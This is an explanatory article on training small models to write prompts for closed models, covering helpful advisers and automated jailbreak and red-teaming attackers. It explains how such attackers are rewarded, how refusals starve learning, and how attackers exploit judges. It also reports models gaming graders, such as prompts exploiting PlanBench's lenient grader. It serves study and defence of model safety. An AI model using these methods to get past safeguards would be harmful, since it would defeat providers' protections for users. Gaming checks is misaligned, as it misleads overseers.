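# Training a small model to write prompts that get past a closed model's safety training

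## Closed models, refusals and prompts written by another model

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text a user sends it is the prompt. People write most prompts, but a second model can write them too, and researchers can train it to improve. The second model writes a prompt, the first model answers, and something scores the answer. Training then makes the second model more likely to write the kinds of prompts that scored well. Customers can use this technique to get more accurate answers from a model they rent. Others can use it to look for prompts that draw out answers the model's maker meant it to refuse. Neither use requires access to the inside of the first model.

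### Closed models and where refusals come from

Training a model sets its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large survey of the field, calls these models open-weight. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send text to its service and receive text back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum that runs from fully closed services, through releases with conditions attached, to unrestricted downloads. Someone who dislikes how an open-weight model behaves can retrain it, and can even train its refusals away, but with a closed model they can only change the prompt.

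Refusals come from the later stages of a model's training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, which gives it no particular reason to treat a dangerous question differently from a harmless one. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. If they consistently prefer refusals to harmful answers, the model becomes likely to refuse similar requests. Developers may also train the model on additional data chosen to make it safer. The model learns to refuse from examples rather than by looking up a list of banned topics, so a request worded unlike anything in the training may fail to trigger a refusal.

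In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human feedback were harder to attack the larger they were, but models that had only received written instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless showed no such trend. Providers of leading closed models often combine safety training with classifiers, which are separate programs that screen content, and with enforcement of their usage rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

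A language model with weights θ assigns a probability p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) to each possible answer y, given the input text x. The provider fixes θ, but the user chooses much of x, so the user can change the distribution over answers, including refusals, without changing the weights.

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested on a harmless task how much a small model's prompts can change a closed model's answers. They trained the small model to write advice for closed models on a benchmark of tax calculations. The advice raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain because the test set held only 25 taxpayers. Advice could also lower accuracy. Before this training, the small model's advice cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper closed model, from 64.8% to 52.0%.

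### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

A jailbreak of a language model is a prompt that makes the model give help its safety training should have made it refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "jailbreak" to 2007, when George Hotz unlocked the first iPhone from its exclusive carrier.

It can be hard to settle what a model should refuse. In June 2026 researchers gave Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 some code with known or deliberately planted security flaws. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied with "fix this code", according to the security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). On June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it understood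 officials to believe someone had found a way to jailbreak the model. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Moussouris thought the whole affair absurd, because defenders need such a model to find and fix flaws. Informed people thus disagreed about whether the model had failed by complying with the second request, which had much the same purpose as the first.

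Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The applicant has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the model obeys, the applicant has hijacked the recruiter's task but hasn't jailbroken the model, because approving a CV isn't forbidden and there was no refusal to overcome. It would be a jailbreak if the recruiter coaxed the model into writing something its provider prohibits, even if the CV contained no hidden instructions.

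The trick with the CV can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's text as one stream and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process inherently marks one part as a command and the rest as material to read. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes it in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) as an attack on applications built on language models, not on the models themselves.

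The term "prompt injection" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies it to any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party. Under that definition, a user can inject instructions directly by typing them. The narrow sense covers only cases like the CV, which the taxonomy classes as indirect prompt injection.

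Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults so that they can be fixed. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Red teaming is defined by its purpose, so a red team may use jailbreaks, prompt injections or any other method that works.

### Learning from text alone

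Reinforcement learning trains a policy by scoring the actions it tries. The policy is whatever chooses what to do in a given situation, an action is the choice it makes, and a reward is a number that measures how well the choice turned out. An update changes the policy so that actions that received high rewards become more likely.

In the tax experiment, the policy was the small advising model. It read a taxpayer's details and the closed model's first attempt at the calculation, and its action was to write advice, which the closed model used to revise its answer. The reward was 1 if the final figure was correct and 0 otherwise. After each round, a standard algorithm adjusted the weights of the small model, which the researchers owned. The closed model did not change during training.

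The arrangement suits an outsider because it requires little access to the closed model. A customer has roughly what Vassilev and colleagues call "query access", the ability to send inputs to a trained model and get its outputs back. The customer cannot see the weights or compute gradients, which would show how a small change in the input or the weights would shift the output. The application's standing instructions to the model (its system prompt) are normally hidden too. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return this reasoning to customers only in encrypted form, as Willison noted in August 2026. When a request fails, the text of the refusal may not reveal whether the model declined the request or a separate filter blocked it.

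An outsider sees only the closed model's answers, but can send the same prompt several times, change a few words, and count the results. The service does not grade its answers for this purpose, so the outsider has to supply a judge that turns each answer into a reward. Repeated calls also cost money. Asawa and colleagues estimated that training one of their advisers directly against a leading model would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars, so they trained against cheaper models. The provider could also inspect every one of those calls, since they would pass through its computers.

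### Three users of one technique

An attacker, a provider and an ordinary customer can all run this same cycle, differing mainly in the reward they use.

An attacker wants forbidden help and so rewards answers that supply it. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) took the attacker's role for research. They rewarded the target's replies more the closer they came in meaning to a reference answer from a model without safety training. They attacked only small open-weight models, some of them behind open safety filters, so their results give little direct evidence about the big providers' closed models.

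A provider that red-teams its own model rewards almost the same thing as an attacker does: prompts that produce answers the provider would not want the model to give. An attacker may be satisfied with a single prompt that keeps working, but a provider needs many different failures to repair the model, so variety matters to it nearly as much as success. *GPT-Red* (2026) is a recent example that uses self-play to automate red teaming at scale.

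Asawa and colleagues rewarded answers for doing the task well. Besides the tax calculations, they rewarded translations from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, for their similarity to a reference translation, and reviews for suiting the unstated preferences of a particular reader. None of these rewards depended on whether an answer was harmful.

### From hand-written attacks to a trained attacker

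People were provoking chatbots into bad behaviour long before anyone automated it. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users had led it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Developers tried to catch such failures in advance with test questions written by hand or built from templates. A trained attacker appeared in February 2022, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) later called seminal. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe a progression from hand-crafted jailbreaks to automated ones, but the studies of hand-written jailbreaks they cite date from 2023 and 2024. "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), which a researcher quoted by SecurityWeek cited as a prolific real-world example, also became famous mostly in those years.

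Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, were testing a chatbot of DeepMind's own. It ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot replied, and a much smaller classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. In the reinforcement learning version the attacker's objective was to maximise

E[r(x, y)],

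the expected value of the classifier's score r, where x is a question from the attacker and y is the chatbot's reply to it. The method needed no view inside either the chatbot or the classifier. Perez and colleagues wanted it that way so that it would work with many different targets and many different classifiers. The same choice means that an outsider could use it. Their main attacker was as large as its target, but they report that smaller ones were effective too.

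Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, more than 18,000 failures. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions in the most successful run contained the word "invisible". The attacker was repeatedly asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A provider who fixed that one weakness might have removed most of the failures.

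Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and included a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's original way of writing. Raising the penalty made the attacker's questions more varied but less successful. With a somewhat higher penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier study. At most 19% of the questions from attackers trained by reinforcement learning were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the human questions. Perez and colleagues took this difference as a sign that people and models find different faults, and recommended using both.

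The attacker could learn to elicit only the kinds of text that the classifier detected, and classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. The target was also easy to attack by later standards, because it had only a hand-written introduction to guide its behaviour and no training in refusing requests. The 40% therefore measures how often a trained attacker could make such a chatbot say something offensive, which is much easier than getting forbidden help from a model trained to refuse.

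## How a small model learns to prompt a model it cannot change

The adviser in the tax experiment is a prompt policy, a model trained to write a prompt, or advice to add to a prompt, for each input to another model, called the target. The target's weights stay fixed, so training changes only the policy's weights. Anyone can check the scores on harmless tasks such as tax returns and book reviews, which makes it easier to see what the training does and where it fails.

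### One round of training

In one experiment Asawa and colleagues had models write reviews of books and films for five named users. Each user preferred a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, but neither model received these preferences. The policy was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and the target was OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini. Training on one request takes four steps:

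1. The policy reads the request, for example a review of *Frankenstein* for a user named Matei, and writes several pieces of advice. They differ because a language model draws its words at random from the probabilities it assigns.
2. The target writes one review for each piece of advice.
3. A program scores each review by its length.
4. The training algorithm changes the policy's weights, so that advice like the high-scoring pieces becomes more likely and advice like the low-scoring pieces less likely.

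The score was 1 / (1 + |L − P| / P), where L is the length of the review and P is the length the user prefers. Matei preferred ten words, so a ten-word review would score 1, a 20-word review 0.5, and a 550-word review about 0.02. Before training, the policy generated prompts that described Matei as liking detailed analysis and recommended a length of 500 to 600 words. After training, the recommended length was 8 to 10 words.

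A little notation shows why the method needs no view inside the target. Write π<sub>φ</sub>(a | x) for the probability that a policy with weights φ gives advice a on input x, and p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x, a) for the probability that the target then answers y. Training tries to maximise the expected reward

J(φ) = E[r(x, y)],

where the policy supplies a and the target supplies y. The direction in which to change φ is the gradient

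∇<sub>φ</sub>J = E[r(x, y) ∇<sub>φ</sub> log π<sub>φ</sub>(a | x)].

The formula needs only the derivative of the policy's own probabilities, which the policy's owner can compute. The target only supplies answers.

The scores are noisy because the target also picks its words at random and may answer badly after good advice. Asawa and colleagues considered averaging the scores of several answers to the same advice, but they could not afford the extra calls to the target.

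### Comparing each attempt with its group

A raw score doesn't tell the algorithm much. A 0.6 may be excellent on a hard input and poor on an easy one. Some methods train a second network, a critic, to predict what score to expect, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the critic is typically as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm Asawa and colleagues used, does without one. It makes several attempts at the same input and compares them with each other. For a group of G attempts with rewards r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of attempt i is

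A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The advantage replaces r in the gradient above. A positive advantage makes every word of that piece of advice more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. Standard versions also limit how much one update can change the policy.

Suppose the policy writes eight pieces of advice about one taxpayer, and only one leads the target to the correct figure. That one gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and the advantage would be +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

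A lone success therefore gets more than two and a half times the push of a success in an evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to this effect of dividing by the standard deviation: when nearly all the attempts agree, the advantages grow. That doesn't mean such groups teach the most overall. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with rewards of 0 or 1 the whole group's update is

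σ(s<sub>+</sub> − s<sub>−</sub>),

where σ is the group's standard deviation and s<sub>+</sub> and s<sub>−</sub> are the averages of ∇<sub>φ</sub> log π<sub>φ</sub> over the successes and the failures. The multiplier is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for an even split.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that input. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens in a group of G attempts with probability p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. For an input on which one attempt in twenty succeeds, that is about 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick put the average at 44% for a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates.

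Silent groups can stall training. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school maths problems using groups of four. In one logged run, 69% of the groups were silent. Accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% on average, whereas groups of eight brought it to 81.7%. Giving every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group, brought it to 73.8% even with groups of four. These models were learning to answer questions themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to a prompt policy, where each silent group also wastes paid calls to the target.

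Researchers can reduce the waste by choosing which problems to train on. When the target was an agent that repaired software, Asawa and colleagues kept only the problems it had solved without advice at least once in five tries, which left 56 of 100. A graded reward, like the one for review length, also helps because its scores rarely tie.

### What the advisers learned, and where they failed

On the tax benchmark, the policy trained on 75 taxpayers with GPT-4.1 mini as its target. Its advice lowered that model's accuracy before training, but afterwards raised it from 64.8% without advice to 76.8%. With no further training, the same policy then produced the 18-point gain for GPT-5.2.

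Advice from the untrained small model also hurt the software agent, though less obviously. It cut the average number of steps from 19.1 to 13.7, which was the aim, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. With advice from the trained model, the agent took 14.4 steps and again solved 61.2%. The reward was zero for an unsolved problem and between 0.5 and 1 for a solved one, depending on speed, so advice that saved steps by making the agent give up early earned nothing.

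The experiments on personal taste show most clearly that an adviser can learn information nobody gave it. The trained adviser averaged 0.94 out of 1 for matching users' preferred review length. On a similar task, where users wanted different reading levels, the reviews matched the right level 99.6% of the time. Both times, the adviser beat a prompt that listed every user's preference. The gap was larger with 100 users. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with the adviser. The adviser's instructions did include a hint to think about length. After five passes through the training data, it scored 0.941 with the hint and 0.749 without it. It needed up to 20 passes to catch up without the hint.

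Advice helps only if the target lacks something the adviser can supply. Asawa and colleagues trained a 7B adviser for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and found no significant improvement. They concluded that the target already knew whatever the adviser could have learned. Results on translation from Kalamang fit this explanation. The adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation, but it raised GPT-5's score, initially 46.2, by only 1.6 points.

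*ExecTune* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at Amazon, tested the recipe on easier maths with a different target. A policy of only 1.7 billion parameters advised Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose accuracy on school maths problems rose from 70.9% to 84.6%. But the small model scored 73.4% by itself, so it may have helped partly by solving problems and passing on the answers. In their own version of the training, Lingam and colleagues first had the policy imitate successful strategies written by a stronger model. They also used a judge to check that the advice did not contain the final answer, and reduced the reward whenever the target did worse with advice than without it. This raised accuracy to 93.6%, well above the result from simple reward training.

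Long tasks make it harder to tell which advice mattered. In *Prompt-R1*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to prompt a large one over several turns, and an agent may take dozens of steps before its result is scored. GRPO then gives all the advice the same credit or blame for that result. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for flights correctly but guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. The failed booking also counts against the advice about searching. To address this, they have another model read the failed episode and suggest corrections, and the adviser learns mainly from the corrections at points where its advice seems to have made a difference. On a test of using software tools, their 8B advisers for Gemini and Claude agents scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher than advisers trained on the final reward alone.

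Such a policy can also be trained without reinforcement learning. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) ran a closed financial research agent under several strategies on questions with graded answers. A model that could see the grades wrote advice that would have helped, and an 8B model learned to produce that advice from the question alone. The 8B model's advice raised the agent's score on a public benchmark from 52.9% to 56.6%. Unlike GRPO, which needs only a numerical reward, this method needs a good explanation of each failure.

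### The cost of calling the target

The number of calls to the target is the number of training examples, times the number of passes through them, times the size of the group. The estimate by Asawa and colleagues assumed 200 examples, 20 passes and groups of eight:

200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls.

If each call cost ten cents, 32,000 calls would cost $3,200, which is consistent with their estimate of thousands of dollars. These sizes are realistic, because their Kalamang task had 200 training examples and took 20 passes. The tax task had fewer examples but took 40 passes, for a total of 24,000 calls with groups of eight.

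A surrogate is a cheaper model that stands in for the real target during training, as GPT-4.1 mini did for GPT-5.2. The policy writes ordinary language, so a different model can follow its advice. The review-length adviser had trained with GPT-4o mini, yet it raised the average score of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 0.433 to 0.836. But on length and on explaining maths, the advisers did less well with GPT-5 than with the model they had trained with. These results don't settle whether attacks carry over, because following helpful advice doesn't require a model to act against its safety training.

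Someone who has the target's weights would do better to train it directly. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on Kalamang with an open 7B target that initially scored 31.2 points. Direct reinforcement learning raised its score to 42.4, and a 3B adviser raised it to 39.0. The adviser therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training.

### One prompt for every input

A prompt policy has to run every time the target does, which adds cost and delay. Prompt optimisers avoid this by searching for one good prompt and using it for every input. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a collection of candidate prompts. It tries one on a few examples and shows a language model the answers, reasoning and error messages. That model explains what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, it joins the collection. GEPA picks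 the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one example, so that it doesn't keep revising one prompt that did well early.

An error message gives an optimiser more information than a score of 0, so GEPA needs fewer trials. Across six benchmarks, it raised the average score of the open-weight Qwen3 8B by 9.6 points with about 3,900 trials per benchmark, while GRPO raised it by 3.7 points with 24,000. GRPO was changing the weights of the answering model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how GEPA would perform against a trained adviser. On the closed model GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

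Asawa and colleagues compared GEPA with their advisers, giving both the same number of reward evaluations. GEPA scored 58.4% on the tax task, worse than no advice. It made no difference on Kalamang and little on personal preferences. These tasks favour a policy that can write a different prompt for each input. A single prompt has to cover every case and, as Koyluoglu points out, it grows long while much of it applies to only some inputs.

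Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, combined the two approaches. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 9B, but had it write one reusable prompt for a whole benchmark. The model read ten of the target's attempts, along with the target's reasoning and the correct answers, and wrote a prompt meant to fix the mistakes. Its reward was the target's accuracy on those ten questions under the new prompt. One prompt from training told the target to trace every step, avoid words such as "probably" and use fixed wording for the last line. The reward did not measure how such instructions might affect the target's refusals.

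The target was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The table shows its accuracy on logic puzzles (Enigmata), difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and block-stacking plans (PlanBench) when given prompts from different writers.

| Writer of the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
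| Qwen3.5 9B, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

The trained model beat GEPA and two much larger models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two of the three benchmarks. But Singhal and colleagues had trained a separate copy for each benchmark, and each copy had written 12,800 prompts for this one target, while the two larger models had only the ten attempts to work from. The small model had mostly gained practice with a particular kind of problem. On a fourth benchmark that none of the copies had trained on, they reached 53% to 54%, compared with 50% for the untrained model, 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66% for GEPA. When tested with other targets on the logic puzzles, the prompts raised the larger gpt-oss-120b's score by 12.3 points but on average slightly lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 nano and Claude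 Haiku 4.5.

This method also needs many answers from the target during training. Scoring 12,800 prompts on ten questions each takes about 128,000 answers, four times the number that Asawa and colleagues had thought too expensive to get from a leading closed model. Singhal and colleagues could afford it because they ran the open target themselves, and a training run took 9 to 14 hours on five processors. The saving comes after training, because the finished prompt can be used without running an adviser.

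The original PlanBench grader accepted any plan that worked, however long. Many of the prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 exploited this by telling the target to take every stack apart and rebuild it from the table. Singhal and colleagues noticed this only after training and switched to a test that accepts only the shortest plans. The results table shows scores from the stricter test, which lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 23.0 points, Claude Opus 5's by 20.3 and the trained model's by 15.9.

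The same method can also optimise prompts for a harmful goal. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward so that it searched for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths while leaving the task intact. GEPA found a few irrelevant facts that cut accuracy from 76% to 10% when placed among the instructions. In most of its responses, GPT-5 Mini copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

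## What changes when the reward favours forbidden answers

The training cycle that produced the tax adviser can also produce an attacker. But the adviser had successes to learn from at the start, because GPT-4.1 mini got about half the returns right even with the untrained model's bad advice. A target with safety training may refuse everything an untrained attacker sends, leaving it no successes to learn from. Much of the design work on trained attackers tries to solve this problem, but the usual fixes create others. Some attackers learn to satisfy the judge without getting any harmful help, and others find one trick and repeat it.

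### Why refusals starve the learner

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gets a harmful answer. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is

1 − 0.999<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.8%.

With a yes-or-no reward, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every prompt fails. It would need about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 calls to the target, for each group that changed its weights. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 succeeded far more often at the start. Before training, 3.7% of its questions drew an offensive reply, so about 26% of groups of eight would contain at least one success.

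An average success rate can make the problem look milder than it is. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, had Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model with no training in attacks, write prompts for 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The target was Llama 3 8B, another small open-weight model. A single attempt at each request succeeded 7.5% of the time. If request b succeeds with probability p<sub>b</sub> on each attempt, the expected share of requests broken within N attempts is the average over all requests of

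1 − (1 − p<sub>b</sub>)<sup>N</sup>.

If every request had been equally hard, 120 attempts at each would have succeeded at least once on more than 99.9% of them, but they did so on only 49%. For about half the requests, the chance of success was too small to show up in 120 attempts. An attacker most needs to improve on those requests, and a yes-or-no reward gives it nothing to learn from there.

### Partial credit, and how attackers exploit it

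One solution is to make the target easier at first. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained copies of a target on harmful material until their refusals had weakened to different degrees. The attacker practised on the weakest copy and moved on to stronger ones, so it had some success at every stage. Weakening a copy requires access to the weights, so an outsider can do this only with an open-weight model, and the resulting attacks may not work on a closed one.

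The other solution is a graded reward, which gives partial credit for a failed attempt. A reply that discusses the topic before declining scores slightly higher than a flat refusal, and the attacker can learn from the difference. Hu and colleagues scored replies on several scales, including how specific the reply was and how confident a judge was that it fulfilled the request. On one request, the untrained attacker had failed all 120 attempts. With graded rewards, it succeeded 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4 times in successive rounds, whereas a yes-or-no reward would have given it nothing to learn from in the first four.

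Partial credit is risky in group-relative training because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If seven attempts score 0.10 and one scores 0.12, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among seven failures. So when all eight replies are refusals and the judge's scores differ only by chance, the update pushes the policy just as hard towards the attempt that happened to score highest.

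The evidence on which reward works better is mixed. Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared a graded reward with a yes-or-no reward on four small open-weight models. The graded reward was the similarity in meaning between the target's reply and a reference answer, and the yes-or-no reward was 1 when that similarity passed 0.7. The graded reward did better on the two Llama models, with 36.8% success against 32.4% on Llama 3.2 1B, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The yes-or-no reward did clearly better on Qwen3 4B (63.1% against 46.4%) and Tiny Aya (59.2% against 49.4%). The researchers suggest that the Llama models refuse more often, which makes successes too rare to learn from with a yes-or-no reward. The graded reward also did better in every test where they added safety filters around the target, which fits this explanation. But they counted an attack as successful when similarity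 reached 0.7 and the reply contained no refusal words. The yes-or-no reward was therefore almost the same as the final measure, which gave it an advantage wherever successes were common enough to learn from.

Similarity is also a poor sign of harm. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduced the similarity reward that Mohammedalamen and colleagues borrowed, and reported it alongside GPT-4's judgement of whether each reply answered the question. Against Llama 2 70B, replies to an earlier attack called PAIR had an average similarity of 0.70, but GPT-4 judged only 0.9% of them successful. The paper's own attacker, RLbreaker, averaged 0.80, with 52.5% judged successful. During training, RLbreaker moved on from a question once similarity passed 0.7, which was PAIR's average.

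Exact rules have loopholes too. In an early experiment, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*) rewarded an attacker for getting a target to produce malware. Whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why, which a simple program can't determine, so their detector only checked whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, and the target usually replied with some code, which the detector counted as a success. The researchers later trained on many goals at once and had a language model check each reply against five yes-or-no questions about the goal. They then saw little of this behaviour in the attacks they inspected.

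Hu and colleagues expected their attacker to drift towards easier questions, so they withheld part of the reward from prompts that shared too few words with the original request. Their results still depended heavily on the judge. The learning attacker succeeded on 47.5% of requests against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b when the judge was a classifier that also supplied part of the reward. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the same replies under the same instructions, the success rate was 7.5%.

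Training against the classifier can't explain most of that fall, because the success rate of an attacker that never learned fell almost as steeply, from 27.5% to 3.5%. Repeated attempts are enough to cause such a fall, since a search that makes 120 attempts and keeps whatever the judge accepts will also keep the judge's mistakes. On the other three targets, the learning attacker lost a somewhat larger share of its successes than the non-learning one, as expected if it had also learned to exploit some of the classifier's mistakes.

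### One attack, repeated

A reward for success alone gives no credit for variety. Once a prompt works, the update makes similar prompts more likely, so the next groups contain more of them, and the policy soon stops producing other kinds. In Perez and colleagues' work, this led the attacker to put the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the collapse in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against the closed model GPT-4 Turbo, starting from a model without safety training because a safety-trained one might refuse to write attacks. Each attacker received a goal, such as getting advice on a particular crime. In the plain version, the reward came from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects unsafe text of any kind.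 By the classifier's measure, that attacker succeeded 96% of the time, but its success rate on the goals it was given was zero, and it wrote nearly the same prompt every time.

To fix this, Beutel and colleagues separated the choice of goals from the training of attacks. A language model can easily list hundreds of different goals, or extract them from records of human red teaming, even though it cannot write prompts that achieve them. For each goal, it writes a question that a judge can answer about the target model's reply, such as whether the text explains how to embezzle money. Reinforcement learning then trains one attacker to take any goal and write an effective prompt. The attacker was also rewarded for staying close to an example prompt for its goal, which kept attacks for different goals distinct.

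Attacks on different goals could still follow the same pattern. To prevent this, Beutel and colleagues had the attacker make several attempts at each goal while seeing its earlier ones, and from the second attempt on they multiplied its reward by a score for novelty. This was, apart from some rescaling,

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

In one version, the researchers first removed the part of each prompt's numerical representation that reflected its goal, so that only differences in style and tactics counted. The parts of the reward were multiplied together, so an attacker could not make up for failed attacks by making them unusual.

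The table shows the results for prompts meant to draw out unsafe text. Higher diversity means that the prompts differ more from each other.

| Attacker | Success by moderation classifier | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar prompts | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
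| Separate goals, novelty reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The third row uses the method from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, which penalises prompts that resemble earlier ones. The method's success varied greatly between training runs, and Beutel and colleagues thought its prompts looked fairly similar to a human reader despite their scores.

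The remedy restored about half of the lost diversity but modestly lowered the success rate. It did much less to make attackers pursue their goals. The attacker trained on single attempts succeeded 15% of the time when judged by the question written for each goal, and those trained with a novelty reward succeeded only 3% of the time. Half of the success reward still came from the moderation classifier, and the attackers had mostly learned to trigger it and ignore the goal.

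A second experiment, on prompt injection, had no general classifier. Most of its goals were harmless in themselves, such as making an assistant mention that the user had won a car, so only the question written for each goal could show whether an injection had worked. Success rose from 2% before training to between 32% and 42%, while diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20 or 0.21. Varied goals seem to keep an attacker's prompts varied when the attacker must meet those goals to earn the reward.

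Other teams have handled variety differently. Guo and colleagues ranked the prompts in each group by how much they differed from the rest and gave a diversity bonus only to those that worked. Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term to a reward that already worked. In one configuration, the attacker's prompts became more varied and it did better on goals it had not trained on, but in another, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

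### Choosing edits to a template

RLbreaker's policy is a small network that reads a numerical summary of the current prompt and picks one of five edits, such as shortening or rephrasing. A helper language model makes the edit, so the policy doesn't write any text. The starting points are jailbreak templates into which the program inserts a harmful question. Because the policy has only five options at each step, it can learn which ones tend to help from relatively few rewards.

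Chen and colleagues tested RLbreaker on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, using 40% of them for training and the rest for testing. GPT-4 judged it successful on 52.5% of the test questions with Llama 2 70B, 100% with Mixtral and 36.9% with the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPTFUZZER, an earlier attack that picks its edits at random, reached 15.0%, 56.9% and 10.3% on the same models. RLbreaker also did clearly worse when its trained policy was replaced with random choices. Everything else stayed the same in that test, so it is better evidence that the learning mattered than the comparison with GPTFUZZER. But RLbreaker kept trying new templates until GPT-4 accepted a reply or the attempts ran out, so any mistaken acceptance ended the search and counted as a success.

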